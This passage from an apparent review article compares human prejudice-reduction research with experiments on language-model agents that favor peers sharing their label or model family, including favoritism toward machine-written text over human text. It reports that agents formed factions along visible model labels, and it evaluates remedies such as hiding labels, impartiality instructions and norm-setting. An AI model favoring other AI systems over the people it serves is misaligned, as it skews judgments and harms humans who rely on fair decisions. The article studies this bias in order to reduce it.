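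The likely reason is publication bias. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, and studies without significant results often go unpublished. When Paluck's team extrapolated the trend to a study of unlimited size, the predicted effect was close to zero.

| Remedy | Studies | Average d | Large studies | Average d in large studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing or blurring group boundaries | 59 | 0.37 | 5 | 0.31 |
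| Imagined or second-hand contact | 137 | 0.37 | 18 | 0.12 |
| Training thoughts and emotions | 107 | 0.35 | 25 | 0.22 |
| Diversity training | 6 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Peer influence and discussion | 40 | 0.27 | 10 | 0.20 |

These experiments mostly measured dislike of real groups, and few used minimal groups. In Balliet's meta-analysis and Lee's simulations, favoritism came from extra help for one's own group, not from hostility to the other. A remedy could therefore reduce dislike without making anyone divide money more evenly.

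Effects can also fade quickly. In 2014 Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 brief ways to weaken an automatic preference for white people over Black people, measured by how quickly participants paired faces with good and bad words. Eight reduced the preference immediately. In 2016 the researchers followed 6,321 people who each received one of nine interventions, including a sham one. All nine reduced the measured preference at first, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. Researchers measured effects a day or more afterward for only 8% of the brief, inexpensive interventions in Paluck's review.

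### Remedies that don't need to last

Fading matters less for a language model. A model without memory between conversations starts each one with the same weights and whatever text the software supplies. If an instruction makes the model fairer in one decision, the software can repeat it before every decision. The instruction doesn't need to change the model permanently, but it won't help with any decision where the software omits it.

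Agents that keep logs are an exception. Chen's agents carried a record of earlier rounds into each new decision, and in most models that record increased favoritism. Later entries can weaken the effect of an instruction at the start of such a log, so researchers should test the instruction after many rounds as well as at the beginning. Clearing the log would also erase any useful information about which peers are reliable.

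Further training can change a model's behavior without a reminder in each prompt, so it resembles lasting change in a person more closely than prompting does. As with people, the change needs follow-up tests on tasks that the training didn't include.

### Hiding group membership

Evaluators can't discriminate by group if they don't know who belongs to which group. The best-known human example is the orchestra audition behind a screen. In 2000 Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse analyzed records from major US orchestras and concluded that screens had helped women advance and get hired. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because many of the estimates were imprecise and the screen seemed to hurt women in semifinal rounds. Critics, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, have also noted that women did worse in blind auditions in the raw data. Goldin and Rouse found the benefit by comparing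 the same musicians with and without a screen, since blind auditions may have attracted weaker female candidates.

Hiding group membership can also remove a helpful bias. In a French experiment published in 2015, Luc Behaghel and colleagues found that firms interviewed fewer minority applicants when résumés were anonymous. The firms had volunteered for the study and may previously have made allowances for these applicants.

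For language models, the evidence for hiding labels is much stronger. Del Giudice and colleagues found factions in all 24 settings with visible family labels and in none of the 12 without them. Groups with true labels also took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more tokens. Labels reduced success more in larger groups. In the removal game, the success rate with labels was 89% of the rate without them for nine agents, but only 61% for twelve. The team recommends hiding model names from the agents but keeping them in the coordinating software for debugging and accountability.

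A developer can delete a label completely, but other clues may remain. Chen's agents still recognized unlabeled peers by their names until the peers received new names. Writing style is harder to remove, and current models can often tell machine prose from human prose, so deleting the word "AI" may not hide authorship from them. Rewriting everything in one style would hide more, but it would also remove differences that a judge may need to assess.

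Hiding an AI label also won't always help human writers. In *The human-authorship halo*, labeling passages as AI-written made models less likely to choose them. Developers therefore need to measure a label's effect on their own task before assuming that removing it will reduce favoritism toward machines.

### Instructions to be impartial

When a label has to stay, a developer can tell the model to ignore it. Lei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o agents that favored peers with similar personas, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. In one prompt, they told the agent to keep its persona but judge answers only by whether they were factually correct, ignoring any background it shared with a peer. In another, they had it list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before deciding. In a third, they had it imagine the views of a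 logician and a skeptic.

All three prompts reduced the favoritism, and the simple instruction worked best. In Lehr's experiment, by contrast, telling models to be neutral barely changed their preference for their own names. This may be because Lei's questions had correct answers, so the instruction gave the agent something else to base its choice on, while Lehr's models were matching names to pleasant and unpleasant words, a task with no correct answer. Lei's instruction also limited the effect of the part of the prompt that told the agent to play a particular person, so it might do less for a model that favors machines without an assigned role.

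The remedy matters most in subjects where the model is less accurate. Across 57 subjects, GPT-4o's favoritism was stronger in those where it answered fewer questions correctly by itself (r = −0.70). Adding dissimilar peers didn't remove the problem. Similar peers who were outnumbered three to one still led the agent into more errors than dissimilar peers who were outnumbered by the same ratio.

A more elaborate approach gives models the exercises that psychologists give people. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turned five of these into three-step procedures: replacing a stereotype, imagining someone who contradicts it, looking for details about the individual, taking that person's perspective, and recalling a positive encounter with the group. The researchers put the procedures in prompts, trained models on examples of them, or had models use them to revise their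 first answers. They tested two Llama models and Qwen3.5-27B on five sets of questions about social stereotypes.

Revision worked best. The top two methods on every model included it, while training alone produced smaller and less consistent gains. The five exercises performed about equally well on Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Raj and colleagues compare them directly. This suggests that their shared element, asking the model to find and correct a biased assumption, matters more than the psychological theory behind each exercise.

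That element may be hard to apply to AI favoritism. A model can find the bias in a sentence such as "All members of this group are dishonest" on a second reading because the sentence states it openly, but a recommendation for a machine-written product listing may contain no such statement. The model would have to notice that it had chosen the listing for its style, and its explanation might not mention style.

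### Information about individuals

People may rely on group membership because they know little else about someone. If so, giving them relevant facts about the person should reduce the influence of group membership. A 1996 review by Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard found that specific information about a person usually affected people's judgments much more than stereotypes did.

Most of Chen's models likewise favored a generous outsider over a stingy insider. A developer could help an agent choose whose answer to trust by showing it how often each peer had been right on similar questions.

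But the information has to be relevant. Lei's personas included details such as a peer's age, job and values, from which the agent could tell which peer resembled it but not which one was right. A record of each peer's accuracy would be more useful, provided that the person or program keeping it doesn't share the agent's bias. If a judge model that favors machine text scores everyone's past work, its scores will make the machine peers look more reliable than they are.

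### A shared larger group

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that people will treat outsiders better if they come to see both sides as members of one larger group. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) explains that this approach extends the benefits of in-group favoritism to former outsiders rather than trying to eliminate it. For instance, two rival departments might cooperate more if their members thought of themselves mainly as employees of the same company.

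In Paluck's review, interventions targeting group boundaries had one of the larger average effects. But only five of the studies were large, and their average effect of 0.31 had a standard error of 0.15, so the true average could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The category also includes other methods, such as emphasizing differences among members of an out-group.

A common goal alone seems insufficient to remove group favoritism in models. All the agents in Del Giudice's games had the same objective and succeeded or failed together, yet they still divided along visible labels. The prompts didn't give the agents a shared identity to replace the separate ones, so this isn't a full test of Gaertner and Dovidio's idea. A better test would compare a prompt with separate labels, one with a single team name for everyone, and one with both.

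The wording of such a prompt could matter a lot. When Chen replaced "group" with "team" in the version where giving was free, favoritism based on the label alone reached the maximum of ten points in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The word "team" apparently strengthened the boundary between the two sides. If everyone belonged to one team, the word might lead a model to treat them alike, but Chen didn't test that.

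A shared identity might also make models too trusting. The models in Soffer's study accepted more wrong answers from peers who shared their label. Telling a model that humans and AI systems are all on its team could lead it to give more weight to human answers, including wrong ones. This remedy is therefore better suited to dividing resources than to judging who is correct.

### Contact between groups

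The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups can reduce prejudice when the groups have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authorities. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies and concluded that contact generally reduces prejudice, even when not all these conditions are met. But only 5% of the studies were experiments, and in the others, less prejudiced people may have sought out more contact.

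Paluck, Green and Green (2019) found 27 studies that had randomly assigned contact between groups and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, and 24 of 27 comparisons favored it. But the average reduction was only 0.016 in the three studies that had specified their analysis in advance, compared with 0.451 in the rest. No study had tested Allport's conditions for successful contact by varying them, and none had examined racial or ethnic contact among people over 25.

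Three studies are too few to settle the question, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Lowe (2024), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, combined results from 34 preregistered experiments covering 35,391 participants in 20 countries, using only the main outcomes the researchers had named beforehand. Contact alone improved relations by about one-twentieth of a standard deviation. Most of the interventions met most or all of Allport's conditions, so poor conditions don't explain the small effect. Contact affected how people treated the group members they had met more than how they treated the other group in general.

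Contact between groups can change behavior without changing attitudes. In an experiment in Iraq, Salma Mousa added Muslim players to some teams in a Christian soccer league. Christians on the mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims months later, Paluck and colleagues report, but their attitudes toward Muslims in general did not improve. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren assigned Christian and Muslim men to mixed or separate computer classes. Men in the mixed classes discriminated less than men in the separate classes, but mainly because the separate classes had increased discrimination.

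In an early test on language models, *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) simulated contact with a sentence in the prompt. They asked three models questions such as whether the user should collaborate with deaf students on a project. Some prompts first said that the user had always been in class with such students and admired their dedication, while others said the user found them distracting. They counted a refusal to collaborate, or a recommendation to avoid the group, as biased.

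| Model | No contact described | Positive contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 27.5% | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Tulu | 10.0% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| NousHermes | 32.4% | 17.5% | 42.8% |

The answers changed in the direction that the contact hypothesis predicts, but the models may simply have responded sensibly to the prompt without changing how they treated the group. A user has good reason to work with classmates they admire and not with ones they find distracting. When the questions asked what was likely or frequent instead of what the user should do, most scores stayed near 50% whatever contact the prompt described. Those scores are weak evidence about prejudice, because a model that gives the same answer to "collaborate" and "avoid" will also score 50%.

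The researchers then trained Llama 2 on contact prompts paired with unbiased answers. After training on questions about likelihood, its rate of biased answers to "should" questions without contact fell from 27.5% to 1.7%. But after training on "should" questions, the rate for questions about frequency with positive contact stayed at about 50%. Because the training supplied the desired answers, it can't show that contact itself caused the improvement.

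Chen's simulations are closer to real contact, since every agent dealt with a member of the other group in each round. In most models, favoritism increased with the number of rounds. Allport had warned that casual contact without the right conditions could mean "the more contact the more trouble", and Chen's task made each pair of peers compete for the same points. The simulation is worth repeating with tasks that members of both groups must solve together.

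### Changing the norm

People often adjust their behavior to what they believe their group approves of. In Paluck's review, peer influence had a modest average effect, but that effect shrank less in large studies than most others did. The effect also depends on who conveys the norm. In a 2017 experiment by Kevin Munger, automated Twitter accounts rebuked white men who had used a racist slur against other users. Only rebukes from accounts that had many followers and appeared to belong to white users reduced the harassment on average, and the effect weakened over the next two months.

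Changing the norm is among the remedies with the best direct evidence in models. Favoritism in Chen's agents nearly disappeared after a scripted history in which everyone shared evenly. Norms also affected how the agents responded to mistreatment by their own group. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group did more to repair the damage than an apology or compensation from the offenders.

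A developer could use this by including examples of impartial decisions in an agent's prompt. The examples should show decisions that went for and against each side on the merits, because an agent that saw only decisions favoring humans might learn to favor humans. A few examples also may not outweigh the associations with "AI" and "human" that the agent learned in training.

### Changing the payoffs

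Paying people a fixed amount made them fairer in Karp's experiment but not in Gagnon and Bourhis's. Shared rewards may also help. In a cricket league that Lowe organized for men of different castes in India, playing on the same team generally improved relations, while playing against each other had mixed effects.

Letting Chen's agents keep points weakened the label's effect, but raising the stakes further made no difference. GPT-4.1 mini showed about the same effects, as a share of the total, whether the agent had 4 coins or 100 to divide. Agents also still showed favoritism learned from their history when they had to give something up for it.

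A model recommending a product has no points to keep, so it isn't obvious how to include this remedy in its prompt. Developers could instead train the model on pairs of human and machine answers to questions with known solutions, rewarding it for picking the correct answer. The human answer should be correct in half the pairs and the machine answer in the other half, so that the model can't earn a high reward by always choosing the human answer or always choosing the machine one.
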